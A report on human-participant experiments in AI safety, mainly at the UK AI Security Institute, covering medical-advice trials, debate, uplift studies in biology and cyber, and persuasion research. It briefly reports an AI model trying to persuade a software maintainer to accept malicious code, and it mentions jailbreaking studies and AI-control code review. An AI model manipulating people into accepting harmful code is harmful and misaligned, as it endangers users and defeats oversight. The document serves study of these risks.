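# Human-participant research in government AI safety institutes and among AI safety funders, 2023 to 2026

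## Why AI safety research began to need human participants

Human-participant research in AI safety collects data from people, most of whom use or talk to an AI system during the study, to find out what risks the system poses. Psychologists and medical researchers have experimented on people for generations, but AI safety grew largely out of computer science, and its researchers mostly studied models. In late 2023, new government institutes and some private funders began paying for experiments on whether AI helps novices do dangerous things, whether it shifts people's beliefs, and how it affects people who confide in it. Anna Gausen reported in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (2025) that nearly 100,000 people had taken part in the experiments of a single team at the British institute.

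### What a test of the model leaves out

Most safety tests put questions to a model and grade the answers. A benchmark is a fixed set of such questions, usually graded automatically. In red-teaming, testers try to provoke the model into harmful output. *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2024) cites reviews showing that most safety evaluations look at single responses to prompts that researchers wrote. Such tests are cheap and easy to repeat, and they are enough for some harms, since a grader can recognise a toxic sentence without watching anyone read it. But a grader who finds manipulative language in a response cannot tell from the text alone whether it would manipulate anyone. That depends on the reader and, as Gausen points out, on how long the conversation lasts and where it takes place.

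Asking a chatbot about a medical symptom is an everyday use of AI. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 adults in Britain short medical scenarios written by doctors. Participants had to name the conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The rest used their usual methods, mostly web search or their own knowledge.

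When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. People without an assigned model had odds of naming a relevant condition 1.76 times as high as those of people with one. The two groups of people did not differ detectably in their choice of what to do.

The transcripts suggest where information was lost. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out some of the relevant information. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds to three quarters of all conversations, but many users then left it out of their answers. The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was advised to lie down in a dark room and the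 other, correctly, to seek emergency care.

Tests without human participants did not predict these results. In several cases a model scored above 80% on matching exam questions while the people using it scored below 20%. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with simulated users, each played by a language model. The simulated users did better than the real ones, and their results correlated only weakly with those of real users. The three models date from 2024 and are well behind current ones, which may ask better follow-up questions, so the size of the gap probably does not carry over to today's systems. The finding that exam questions and simulations failed to predict the gap is more likely to hold.

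### The terms of an experiment

The medical study was a randomised controlled trial (RCT), which assigns people to groups by chance. People who choose to consult a chatbot may differ from people who don't in age, education or how worried they are, and any of these could explain a difference in results. Random assignment spreads these traits roughly evenly across the groups, more reliably when the groups are larger, so researchers can attribute any remaining difference in results to the treatment, here access to a model.

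In AI safety trials, the control group (the group that does not get the treatment) usually has the internet but no AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, lists ways this group can be exposed to AI anyway. Search engines now include AI output in their results, and a participant can use a commercial chatbot at home. Some people in the treatment group may also ignore the AI. Researchers therefore often report the effect of being offered the tool, which statisticians call the intent-to-treat effect, separately from the effect on those who used it.

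Effect size is how large the difference between the groups is. Researchers may give it in percentage points, or as Cohen's d:

d = (average of treatment group − average of control group) / standard deviation

The standard deviation is the typical spread of individual scores, so a d of 0.3 means that the two averages differ by three tenths of that spread. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the treatment did nothing. Small trials can miss a real effect, a problem statisticians call low power. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a p-value below 0.005 for any new claim about the effects of AI, one tenth of the customary 0.05. It also notes that the field has not agreed on how large an effect must be to matter in practice.

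Preregistration means filing a time-stamped plan that commits researchers to specific outcomes and analyses before they collect any data. A team that measures eight outcomes and reports only the two that came out well can make chance results look like real effects, and a public plan lets readers catch this.

Uplift, another term used throughout the field, is the improvement in what a person can do with AI compared with what they can do without it, usually with internet search alone. The same guidelines avoid the word as a main label because it implies that the change is for the better. In the medical trial, access to a model made people worse at naming conditions.

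### Misusers, people affected and supervisors

Trials with the same design can serve different purposes, depending on whom the participants represent. In an uplift trial, they represent possible misusers rather than the people the research is meant to protect. For example, a novice might attempt a laboratory procedure useful for making a virus, with or without AI, and the worrying result is that the novice succeeds.

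In an influence experiment, the participants are the people affected, and researchers measure how AI affects their beliefs, feelings or actions. A large change may itself be the harm being studied, or a small-scale example of it.

In an oversight experiment, participants act as supervisors who must judge, check or correct an AI system's output. The result is worrying if they fail.

Studies with similar designs can put participants in different roles. The medical trial compares performance with and without AI, as an uplift trial does, but its participants represent patients, who would themselves suffer the consequences of a wrong answer. The participants' role also partly affects who is qualified to run a study. It is hard to run a study in which participants grow a virus without a virologist, while psychologists routinely measure attitudes and errors of judgement.

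### The 2019 call for social scientists

In February 2019 Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, both then at OpenAI, published *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, an early and explicit call for experiments on people, though only in their role as supervisors of AI systems. The paper started from a common approach to AI alignment, the task of making AI systems reliably do what people want. In this approach, developers ask people many questions about which actions are better and train the system on the answers. People have biases, lack expertise and run out of time, and the system can inherit the resulting weaknesses in their answers. Irving and Askell expected this problem to grow as AI systems became able to give wrong answers that sound right.

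In 2018, Irving and colleagues had proposed a remedy called debate. Two AI systems argue for different answers to a question, and a human judge picks the winner. Training rewards the systems only for winning, so the scheme depends on the hypothesis that, under the best possible play, the most convincing argument is true. Irving and Askell suspected that a judge above some threshold of ability would see through misleading arguments and reach conclusions that he or she could not have reached alone. With a judge below it, the AI would learn to exploit the judge's prejudices. They did not know whether people are above this threshold, and thought that only experiments could settle it.

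In 2019, AI systems could not debate well enough to make judging them useful, so Irving and Askell proposed using people instead. Two people would debate and a third would judge, in a social science experiment that required no expertise in machine learning. In one of their informal trials, two debaters argued over whether a hidden picture showed a cat or a dog, and each could reveal a single pixel to the judge. The honest debater won most of the time, but Irving and Askell distrusted the result, partly because a judge can expose a human liar by demanding a lot of details quickly, while an AI might lie fluently at any speed. In another trial, on theoretical computer science, the lay judge misunderstood the question and sided with the liar.

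They wanted social scientists to find out how well untrained people judge, whether better judges can be identified or trained, and whether the skill carries over from one subject to another. They also asked which questions and styles of debate suit people best, and whether teams outperform individuals. The disciplines they named included experimental psychology, cognitive science, economics, political science, neuroscience and law. They thought the work might eventually need tens of thousands of participants. OpenAI's *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019), a companion post, announced plans to hire social scientists full time. Neither text discusses novices seeking weapons or users growing attached to a chatbot.

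Researchers still pursue this programme, now with real AI debaters. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue over little-known points of science and technology, and collected 507 human judgments across five experiments. Judges were right 41.3% of the time before a debate and 57.6% after it. Judges who heard a single AI adviser argue for one answer did not improve. Combining several judges by weighted vote raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, a result relevant to the question about teams. Both gains have a p-value of 0.028, well above the 0.005 threshold recommended in the guidelines for AI trials. The debate judges were also less accurate than a coin toss at the start, so they had more room to improve than the judges who heard one adviser.

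Irving joined UK AISI, the British government's AI safety institute, as a research director in April 2024 and later became its chief scientist. The 2019 programme did not move there with him. He wrote in *Why I joined AISI* that most of his time went to safety cases, which are structured arguments that a given AI system is safe. In *Reflections on AISI*, he announced that he would soon leave to found a nonprofit for alignment research.

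### The institutes, the funders and the open question

The British government founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, following the first international AI Safety Summit, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute recruits Google DeepMind researcher* (2024). The US Department of Commerce announced an institute of the same name that month. Both institutes dropped "safety" from their names in 2025. The British one became the AI Security Institute in February, and the technology secretary, Peter Kyle (2025), told Parliament that the new name better reflected its focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The government also said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, according to eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*. The American one became the Center for AI Standards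 and Innovation in June.

Trials about weapons fit that list more easily than trials about lonely chatbot users, but in 2026 the AI Security Institute still named human influence and societal resilience among its research areas. It is less clear how much weight the institute gives them, since only five of the nearly one hundred posts on its blog up to October 2026 are labelled "Human Influence".

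Before governments became involved, AI safety research outside the companies depended heavily on philanthropy. The largest private funder was Open Philanthropy, which mainly spends the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, and which was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Smaller sums came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, backed chiefly by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and from the Long-Term Future Fund, which pools donations. In late 2023, leading AI developers and philanthropies set up the AI Safety Fund, worth over $10 million. By then, some philanthropic money had already gone to social science research on people. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a survey of machine learning researchers, lists an Open Philanthropy grant and the Long-Term Future Fund among its sources of support.

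It is still unclear whether the experiments since 2023 mark a lasting change in the kinds of researchers who get AI safety money, or whether funders have borrowed behavioural methods to study a few threats. It helps to sort the cases by who paid, which disciplines did the work, what role the participants had, and what risk justified the study.

If AI safety research has made a lasting change towards using human participants, one would expect behavioural scientists to hold permanent posts and to win grants as lead researchers in successive rounds of programmes such as the Alignment Project, a British-led fund. Studies would also cover people who supervise AI systems, as well as those who misuse them or are affected by them. If the use is narrow, one would expect one-off contracts about biological weapons or elections, with psychologists advising on the design at most. A large number of participants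 is weak evidence either way, since a small team can recruit thousands of people online. The work could also shrink after succeeding, because, as Ibrahim and colleagues note, once experiments on people have tied a model behaviour to a harm, researchers can test for that behaviour automatically.

*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives an early picture of this research, based on interviews with 16 experts in the summer of 2025. Of the 16 studies discussed, six concerned biology and seven dealt at least partly with misuse. Twelve of the teams included subject-matter experts, and eight included social scientists. The studies seem to cover a fairly narrow set of risks and draw on a fair amount of behavioural expertise, but the interviewers found their experts largely by referral, and almost all of them worked at American institutions. The interviews also covered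 only studies of how AI affects human performance, which leaves out most of the work on persuasion and companionship.

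## Behavioural scientists inside government institutes

UK AISI gave a behavioural scientist a senior post within three months of its founding. Christopher Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, became one of its research directors in January 2024, according to Wadham College's *Christopher Summerfield is appointed Research Director at the UK AI Safety Institute* (2024). The college said the institute would look into issues such as the spread of misinformation and effects on mental health.

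The institute advertises its jobs publicly, so the adverts are a fairly good record of which disciplines it wanted. They do not show whether it hired people from those disciplines, and several of the early ones are undated.

### The first advertisements

One of the earliest research posts was AISI's *Research Scientist for Behavioural Science and AI Research*. The scientist would help lead experiments on how people use AI systems, what the systems enable them to do, and how using them affects people psychologically. AISI wanted to know whether talking to a model changes someone's mood or anxiety, and whether it makes people more likely to believe fake news or conspiracy theories. It also wanted to study uplift in areas where it might be dangerous, such as biosecurity or cybersecurity. This one post covered both influence experiments and uplift trials, which the institute later divided among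 several teams.

Applicants needed significant experience leading experiments on people, for example from graduate study in the cognitive or social sciences. They had to understand research ethics and data protection, and know how to recruit participants through online platforms such as Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies. AISI also wanted experience of research with language models, including prompting or fine-tuning them (training them further for a particular purpose).

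AISI's *Research Scientist for Computational Social Science* role, from the same period, was for someone who studies how digital technology affects society, the economy or democracy. Computational social science applies statistics and computing to large datasets on human behaviour. AISI expected a PhD in most cases, and a background in laboratory experiments, RCTs, usage data or natural experiments, in which an outside event divides people into comparable groups. The work could include designing surveys and analysing language model logs. The role required at least four days a week for twelve months, which an academic on leave could manage.

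In both posts the researchers would design the studies themselves. From the beginning, AISI did more than hire psychologists as occasional advisers to computer scientists, which suggests it was not only interested in borrowing a method.

### Behavioural researchers among biologists

By February 2025, Chem/Bio, the part of the institute that studies whether AI could help people make chemical or biological weapons, also had a "human behavioural research team". AISI was recruiting a research scientist for the team, ideally with experience of behavioural science, RCTs or the study of how people use computers. A background in biology or chemistry was only nice to have. The team had its own human studies lead, and a biosecurity expert ran the wider workstream.

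The scientist might run an online panel, in which participants complete tasks on a website, or help design a randomised controlled trial of whether a model improves people's performance in a wet lab, where they handle liquids, cells and chemicals. They might also give a tool to researchers at a partner institution and measure whether it improved their work, so participants would include experts as well as novices. Other duties included writing questionnaires, checking that they measure what they should, and spotting participants who cheat or make little effort. Checking participants' effort is important in an uplift trial because a bored control group can make AI look more useful than it is.

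AISI seems to have considered the behavioural side of laboratory trials important enough to create a group for it. The post was open only to UK nationals, which is consistent with the secrecy around this part of its research.

### Human Influence, Societal Resilience and Societal Impacts

The rest of the behavioural work is harder to map, because AISI has used three team names for overlapping subjects.

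Of the three teams, Societal Impacts appears earliest in the surviving job adverts. By February 2025 AISI was recruiting for it under Summerfield, the Societal Impacts Research Director. The team studied whether AI could help criminals, undermine trust in information, harm psychological wellbeing or assist malicious social engineering (tricking people into giving away secrets or access). Applicants needed experience of experiments on AI models, people or both. Published work in cognitive, social or political science was desirable.

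Societal Resilience followed in the spring of 2025, again under Summerfield. AISI's *Societal Resilience Data Scientist / Research Scientist* advert described the main task as tracking how people and organisations use AI and what goes wrong. AISI mostly wanted data skills for this, such as writing database queries and building automated data-processing systems. The team's introductory post, *Navigating the uncharted*, set out four priorities: critical overreliance on AI, emotional dependence on it, fraud and crime, and instability in the financial system. The first two are at least partly psychological questions. The team also planned "AI usage experiments" to see how people behave with AI in realistic settings.

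The Human Influence team has the clearest behavioural remit. According to AISI's 2026 *Research Assistant* advert, the topics it studies include persuasion, deception, advice, sycophancy (a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear) and emotional relationships between people and AI. Many of its projects are RCTs. AISI required applicants to have planned and run experiments on people, preferably large online studies or longitudinal ones, which follow the same people over time. It especially wanted people with experience in computer science, computational social science, data science, human–computer interaction, psychology or cognitive science.

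The divisions between the teams became less clear in 2026. AISI's *Research Engineer* advert, which closed on 21 June, was for the Societal Impacts team and listed almost the same subjects as the advert of early 2025. But in December 2025, AISI's *Research Scientist, Open Source Technical Safeguards* advert had assigned nearly the same list to Societal Resilience. In July 2026, AISI's *Strategy & Delivery Adviser* advert described Societal Impacts as the team that uses large RCTs to study how AI influences what people "believe, decide, and do", which is roughly the remit of Human Influence.

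AISI has not announced a merger. AISI's *Current openings at AI Security Institute* still listed Human Influence as a separate department in October 2026, and the department was still publishing under its own name in December. The most likely explanation is that Societal Impacts is an umbrella for the other two, and sometimes also the name of a team. Summerfield's title fits this, as does the speaker biography in AIDAQ's *Konstantin Sietzy*, which describes Sietzy as head of Research Unit 1, a larger division that both evaluates models and works on their societal impacts. Sietzy came from consulting and has worked on health security and pandemic preparedness.

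Summerfield is important to this arrangement because he is the only senior leader with behavioural training named in the recruitment for these teams. The adverts do not name the head of Human Influence or the human studies lead in Chem/Bio. Summerfield was still a research director in mid-2026. By late November, AISI's *Careers* page described Geoffrey Irving as former chief scientist and the machine learning professor Yarin Gal as a former research director. The institute also had new directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

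### Pay, contracts and money

AISI treats its behavioural researchers as technical staff. A Human Influence research assistant earns between £65,000 and £75,000, on the same scale as the institute's engineers. Roughly half of that is a "technical allowance" on top of the civil service base salary. AISI says it pays more because the work requires expertise in frontier AI. The strategy adviser to the Societal Impacts team, by comparison, starts at £44,620.

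The research assistant's post lasted six months and was aimed at people such as recent master's graduates. AISI had earlier offered a similar placement, *Research Assistant Residency in Human Influence*. The other 2026 openings were for a research engineer, an engineering lead and the strategy adviser. The research engineer's post required programming, but experience of designing experiments on people was only desirable. None of these was a permanent research post for a behavioural scientist, the kind of post that would point to a lasting change. However, vacancies show which staff a team lacks and are weak evidence of who already works there. A team with enough psychologists may still need engineers to build websites for its experiments.

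The institute does not publish how much it spends on these teams, including Human Influence. AISI's *About* page gives a total of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, but does not break down either figure by team. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* put the total government commitment at £360 million.

### What AISI promised in May 2025

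In *Our Research Agenda*, published in May 2025, AISI promised or hoped for studies with people in most of its areas of work, including some that have little to do with psychology. The table compares these plans with what had happened by December 2026. "Only planned" means that none of the posts on AISI's blog up to late October 2026 appears to report such a study. Such a study could still exist, because AISI keeps part of its research private.

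| Area | Study with people | Role of participants | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-use science | Details withheld | Possible misusers | Carried out, partly published |
| Cyber misuse | Low-skilled people attempt attacks with AI or with the internet alone | Possible misusers | Carried out and published |
| Criminal misuse | Models attempt long tasks, and people using internet search provide the comparison | Yardstick for the models | Only planned |
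| Human influence: persuasion, relationships, advice | People talk to AI systems, and researchers measure changes in belief, feeling or behaviour | People affected | Carried out and published |
| Human influence: deception | People play a game against AI systems that try to deceive them | People affected | Carried out, results presented in a talk |
| Safeguards | People try to get past a model's protections | Possible misusers | Only planned |
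| Control | People review code written by AI | Supervisors | Only planned |

AISI left dual-use science, its name for research that could be used for both medicine and weapons, out of the published agenda. It later published some results in its report on AI trends. These included internal studies in which novices with a language model succeeded at hard laboratory tasks, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*.

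AISI commissioned RAND, an American nonprofit research organisation, to test whether AI lets unskilled people carry out cyberattacks that would otherwise be beyond them. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that 157 participants, about half of them using AI, worked through three chains of tasks between September 2025 and January 2026. Each chain made up a complete attack. Most differences between the groups were statistically insignificant, and almost nobody finished the harder chains. Half of the AI users had at least one request refused, so the trial measured the models together with their safeguards.

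Aguirre and colleagues recommended that evaluators make studies of human–AI interaction a standard part of cybersecurity assessments. Four weeks later, several members of the same team reported in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (2026) that AI agents using the models of April 2026 had made cyberattacks much more widely available to people without expertise. These agents carry out a series of steps on their own. Such rapid change is a problem for uplift trials in general, because a trial with people takes months and the models may be out of date by the time the results appear. If an agent can do most of the attack by itself, there is also less human skill for a behavioural researcher to measure.

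In its work on crime, among other areas, AISI intended to use people mainly as a baseline for AI models. It planned to give models long tasks and have experts grade their results, and those of people who had only internet search, against the same criteria. It also wanted to calibrate its cyber tests against human performance. In 2026 it published a method for measuring how models could assist in three fraud and cybercrime scenarios. Judging by the summary on AISI's blog, this method tests the models themselves.

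Experiments on people were already the main method in AISI's human influence research when it wrote the agenda, and the team went on to complete most of the promised studies, including a large persuasion study, a study of how people follow personal advice from chatbots, and a longitudinal study of relationships with AI. To study deception, it had designed a chat game in which one player questions another and tries to work out their gender. The player answering may have instructions to lie, and either player may be an AI. Gausen later reported results from 16,000 people in games of this kind. AISI also planned to test persuasion by multimodal systems, which work with sound or images as well as text, but the persuasion results it highlights in *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) come from short text conversations.

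The number of participants is a little uncertain. In December 2025 Gausen gave a total of nearly 100,000, including about 96,500 from her three largest studies. A year later AISI counted dozens of studies and "over 80,000 participants". Both figures may be true, but it is odd that the later one is smaller.

The safeguards work included what AISI called human jailbreaking studies. Jailbreaking means getting a model to do something its developer has tried to prevent. AISI planned to measure how a person's background and training affect their ability to do this, and whether people do better when they collaborate. Such a study would fill a gap, because the institute's own experts are very good at breaking safeguards, but their success is weak evidence of how many ordinary people could do the same. AISI also planned public contests with rewards for successful attacks on AI agents. These contests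 produce many attacks, but they are a poor guide to the abilities of people in general because participants choose to enter.

AISI made its weakest commitment to research on human review of AI work. Its Control team studies how to limit the damage from an AI system that works against its users, for example by having someone check its code. Researchers in this area had often used language models in place of human reviewers. AISI wrote that it would be "excited to see" research on real reviewers, and that it might study how their skills, tools and available time affect their success. In the alignment part of the agenda, AISI named cognitive science as relevant to the human side of alignment methods and wanted methods that hold up when people make systematic errors, but it described no experiment on such errors. The institute has since published work on automated monitoring and a report on whether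 overseeing AI will become harder. Supervisors, the participants Irving and Askell had asked for in 2019, are the group that AISI has studied least.

Some work with human participants fell outside these plans. In February 2026 AISI described a pilot study of how much AI raises workers' productivity on common tasks, done alongside the government's Future of Work Unit. The study is closer to labour economics than to research on a threat.

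### Whether the new name narrowed the work

Most of the evidence suggests that studies of persuasion and loneliness did not shrink after the institute was renamed on 14 February 2025, despite its new emphasis on weapons and crime.

Within two weeks of the renaming, AISI was advertising jobs in Societal Impacts with a new introduction about security risks, but the description of the team was unchanged and still covered psychological wellbeing and trust in information. The Societal Resilience team, which counts emotional dependence among its priorities, appeared after the renaming. The agenda also came later, and it made human influence one of six areas of risk. When The New York Times described the institute's work in 2026, it named cyberthreats, chemical and biological weapons, and the manipulation of human behaviour.

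Some of these studies may have been under way before February 2025, so their publication afterwards is weak evidence about later priorities. Recruitment in 2026 is stronger evidence, because by then the institute had had more than a year to wind the teams down. In October it had eight openings, one of them in Human Influence. A month later it had no technical openings of any kind, so the lack of behavioural openings is not evidence of a change specific to behavioural work.

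The labels on the institute's blog posts provide a rough check. Before the renaming, one of about 25 posts was labelled "Human Influence". It covered a 2024 survey on whether people want AI to behave like a person. Between the renaming and late October 2026, four of roughly 70 posts had the label. The share rose from 4% to about 6%, but one more labelled post before the renaming would have reversed the comparison.

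These numbers are even less informative about budgets. Two of the four later posts are mainly about how models behave. One presents a benchmark of whether AI systems admit to being AI, and the other shows that a user's phrasing affects how sycophantic a model is. The productivity pilot has a different label, and the cyber trial, which RAND published, has no post of its own. A post about an experiment with tens of thousands of paid participants also counts the same as a post about a partnership agreement.

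AISI's stated reasons for the work have changed more than the topics it studies. In the early behavioural science advert, harm to the user's mood or beliefs was reason enough for a study. AISI's December 2026 summary of two years of Human Influence research opened with extremist recruitment, influence operations and foreign agents who use false identities to get jobs at Western companies. It also described an incident from AISI's own testing in which a model tried to persuade a software project's maintainer to accept malicious code. The agenda had already proposed using the team's expertise to understand cyber-attacks that rely on deceiving people.

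Tying persuasion research to security risks probably protects the team, since a security institute can hardly ignore those risks. It could still narrow the team's work over time, because research on lonely users is harder to justify as security and so more likely to be cut if the budget shrinks. The published record shows no such narrowing so far.

### Other governments

The New York Times reported that the American institute, CAISI, would receive about $10 million in 2026, roughly a ninth of UK AISI's annual budget. Large experiments on people would use a substantial part of that $10 million. The American government has also done research on people and AI outside CAISI, including a pilot with novices at Los Alamos National Laboratory.

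The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, provides another American example. In 2024 it announced Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), a programme for developing evaluation methods. ARIA has three levels: model testing, red-teaming, and field testing, in which people use an AI application under fairly ordinary conditions. Field testing follows the same reasoning as the British experiments, but ARIA's existence does not imply that NIST has a standing team of behavioural scientists like the one in London.

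The European Union has taken a regulatory route through its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Developers can use this voluntary code to show they comply with the EU's AI Act, and the European Commission's AI Office oversees the process. The code names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers of the most capable models should assess, alongside cyber-attacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also includes human uplift studies in a list of suitable evaluation methods. This could create steady demand for behavioural researchers, though mainly at AI companies and their contractors. The incentive is fairly weak because developers can choose other methods from the list.

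Canada, Australia, Singapore and Japan have also set up institutes. In May 2026 the Australian institute agreed to work with UK AISI on evaluation methods and to share research findings. Most of the joint projects on AISI's blog test models. AISI and the American institute examined new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, and later the cyber abilities of the Chinese model Kimi K3. A wider exercise in 2025 tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. Model tests are easier to share because each institute can run the same questions on the same system. A persuasion experiment would need participants, ethical approval and local-language materials in each country. The British institute's model testing is therefore likely to spread more easily than its behavioural research, although The New York Times calls the institute a blueprint for other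 governments.

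## Government trials of whether AI helps novices in the laboratory

Most of what governments have published about AI and novices in the laboratory comes from two sources, both from December 2025. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) gives a few headline results, which show a large effect, but the institute has published almost nothing about its method. Los Alamos National Laboratory, a research site of the US Department of Energy, ran a trial with ten of its own staff. That was too few people to measure an effect, though the laboratory described its method in detail.

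### How an uplift trial works

In the AISI methods post *Long-Form Tasks*, Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink call uplift trials the "gold standard" for measuring how useful an AI model is as a scientific assistant. In these trials, people with and without AI get the same task and the same amount of time, sometimes weeks.

Researchers start with a threat model, which describes who might try to do harm, what they want and what resources they have. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues point out in their paper on the Los Alamos trial, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), that the threat model also determines what counts as success. For a lone attacker who wants to cause a public disturbance, recording whether participants finish the task may be enough. An attacker with a specific target might need a certain amount of a substance, so researchers would measure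 how much of a harmless equivalent participants produce.

The participants should resemble the imagined attacker, at least in skill, but they are usually students or employees, and the Los Alamos researchers think a truly representative sample is probably impossible. Security screening is sensible, but it makes this harder by excluding some of the people who most resemble an attacker. In OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), every participant was an American citizen or permanent resident, had passed a criminal background check and had signed a confidentiality agreement.

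The comparison group can use the internet because a lot of dangerous information is already online, and the researchers want to know what AI adds. OpenAI told this group that any use of generative AI, including AI answers in a search engine, would disqualify them.

Participants do a harmless task that requires skills similar to those needed to make a weapon, or they only write down what they would do. Romero-Severson and colleagues think a good laboratory task should above all be safe, even when a beginner makes mistakes. It should also be hard enough that few people or none can finish it without AI, because uplift is hard to detect if most of the comparison group succeeds. They prefer tasks with separate stages, so that someone who fails one stage can still attempt the next and researchers can see which stages AI helps with.

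Researchers can score some physical tasks by checking whether bacteria grew overnight. Graders score written plans using a rubric, which lists what an answer must contain to earn each score. Ideally, the graders do not know which group wrote each plan. The researchers then compare the two groups' results.

### The RAND and OpenAI studies of January 2024

The two best-known early studies, neither of them a government trial, tested planning and access to information rather than laboratory skill. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a RAND exercise in which teams of three played attackers, such as a doomsday cult or a terrorist group. Each of the 12 main teams had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per member, to write a plan for one of four scenarios. For each scenario, one team had only the internet and two also had a language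 model from the summer of 2023.

Four biology experts and four security experts scored the plans from 1 to 9, with each expert judging either biological or operational feasibility. RAND combined the two scores into a measure of viability:

viability = √(biological feasibility × operational feasibility)

This formula, a geometric mean, penalises lopsided plans. A plan that scores 9 for operations and 1 for biology gets a 3, while an ordinary average would give it a 5.

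Teams with a language model averaged 3.30 and teams without one averaged 3.52, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.64). None of the plans was detailed and accurate enough to support an effective attack. One of the two models refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to web search.

With only four teams limited to the internet, the exercise could have missed a fairly large effect. Differences between the teams seemed to matter more than access to a model. Mouton and colleagues had added three teams with other backgrounds, all with access to a model. Two of them, which had little knowledge of biology or language models, finished last and third from last among the 15 teams. The third, which was skilled at jailbreaking, got the highest score but relied mainly on published research. The comparison was also slightly unfair, because the experts didn't discuss this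 team's plan as a group, and those discussions had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Walsh (2024) objected to RAND's conclusion that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack, because the exercise had tested only whether people could write a plan. The objection seems right. A null result from 12 teams, four of which used a model that often refused to help, is weak evidence about biological risk in general.

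OpenAI's study was larger and had a narrower question. It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. The experts used a version that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students used the ordinary one and spent some time trying to get around its safeguards. Biosecurity specialists at the consultancy Gryphon Scientific wrote five research tasks, each about a different biological agent so that nobody could combine the answers into a single plan. They also graded the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4.

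On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points among the experts and 0.25 among the students. It also raised completeness by 0.82 and 0.41 points respectively, though OpenAI suspected that part of this gain came from the length of GPT-4's answers, since people who search the web do not always write down every detail they find. GPT-4 did not make participants faster.

None of these differences was statistically significant. OpenAI required stronger evidence for each one because it compared the groups on several measures and tasks. If it had tested only total accuracy, that difference would have been significant.

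OpenAI argued that the usual statistical tests suit this work poorly because they guard mainly against false alarms, while a missed danger could do far more harm. This is a reasonable argument against treating a null result as reassuring. However, a looser standard of proof requires some agreement on how large an increase would be dangerous, and OpenAI admitted it did not know. Its decision to treat a score of 8 out of 10 as worrying was largely a judgement call.

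Both studies are now mainly of historical interest. The models they tested are several generations old, and RAND itself had published a different view by 2025. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued that models could already guide motivated users towards biological weapons, but they relied on examples and did not compare people with and without AI. OpenAI had itself noted that information alone is not enough to create a biological threat, and researchers later moved from assessing written plans to running trials in real laboratories, the most ambitious of which had 153 participants.

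### What UK AISI has disclosed

By late 2024 AISI had run several uplift studies of scientific tasks, according to Pencharz and colleagues, who called such studies slow and expensive. Their post described a cheaper substitute, in which a model writes laboratory instructions and other models grade them. AISI published its first results from human participants a year later.

In one study, people without a scientific background wrote protocols, or step-by-step laboratory instructions, for producing live virus, a process called viral recovery. Those who used leading AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol compared with those who had only the internet. The confidence interval, the range of values that fit the data reasonably well, was 2.8 to 7.9. On AISI's ten-point rubric, a protocol that scores below five lacks at least one essential component.

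The figure does not mean that AI users were 4.7 times as likely to succeed. Odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure:

odds = p / (1 − p)

Suppose that 10% of the internet group had succeeded, a number invented here for illustration. Their odds would be 0.10 / 0.90, or about 0.11. Multiplying by 4.7 gives odds of 0.52, which correspond to a probability of 0.52 / 1.52, or about 34%. The success rate would therefore be 3.4 times as high. The same odds ratio gives very different results for other baselines, all of them equally invented:

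| Success with the internet alone | Success with AI, odds ratio 4.7 | Range for odds ratios from 2.8 to 7.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.5% | 2.8% to 7.4% |
| 10% | 34% | 24% to 47% |
| 50% | 82% | 74% to 89% |

The policy problem would differ from row to row. With a baseline of 1%, almost all novices would still be unable to write a usable protocol with AI. If half of them could already write one with a search engine, the internet would be a large part of the problem. AISI has not said which case is closest to what it found.

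The result is probably not due to chance. If the interval is the usual 95% one, the p-value is far below the strict threshold of 0.005. If the study simply compared two groups, it would have needed at least about 260 protocols to produce an interval this narrow, though one person may have written several.

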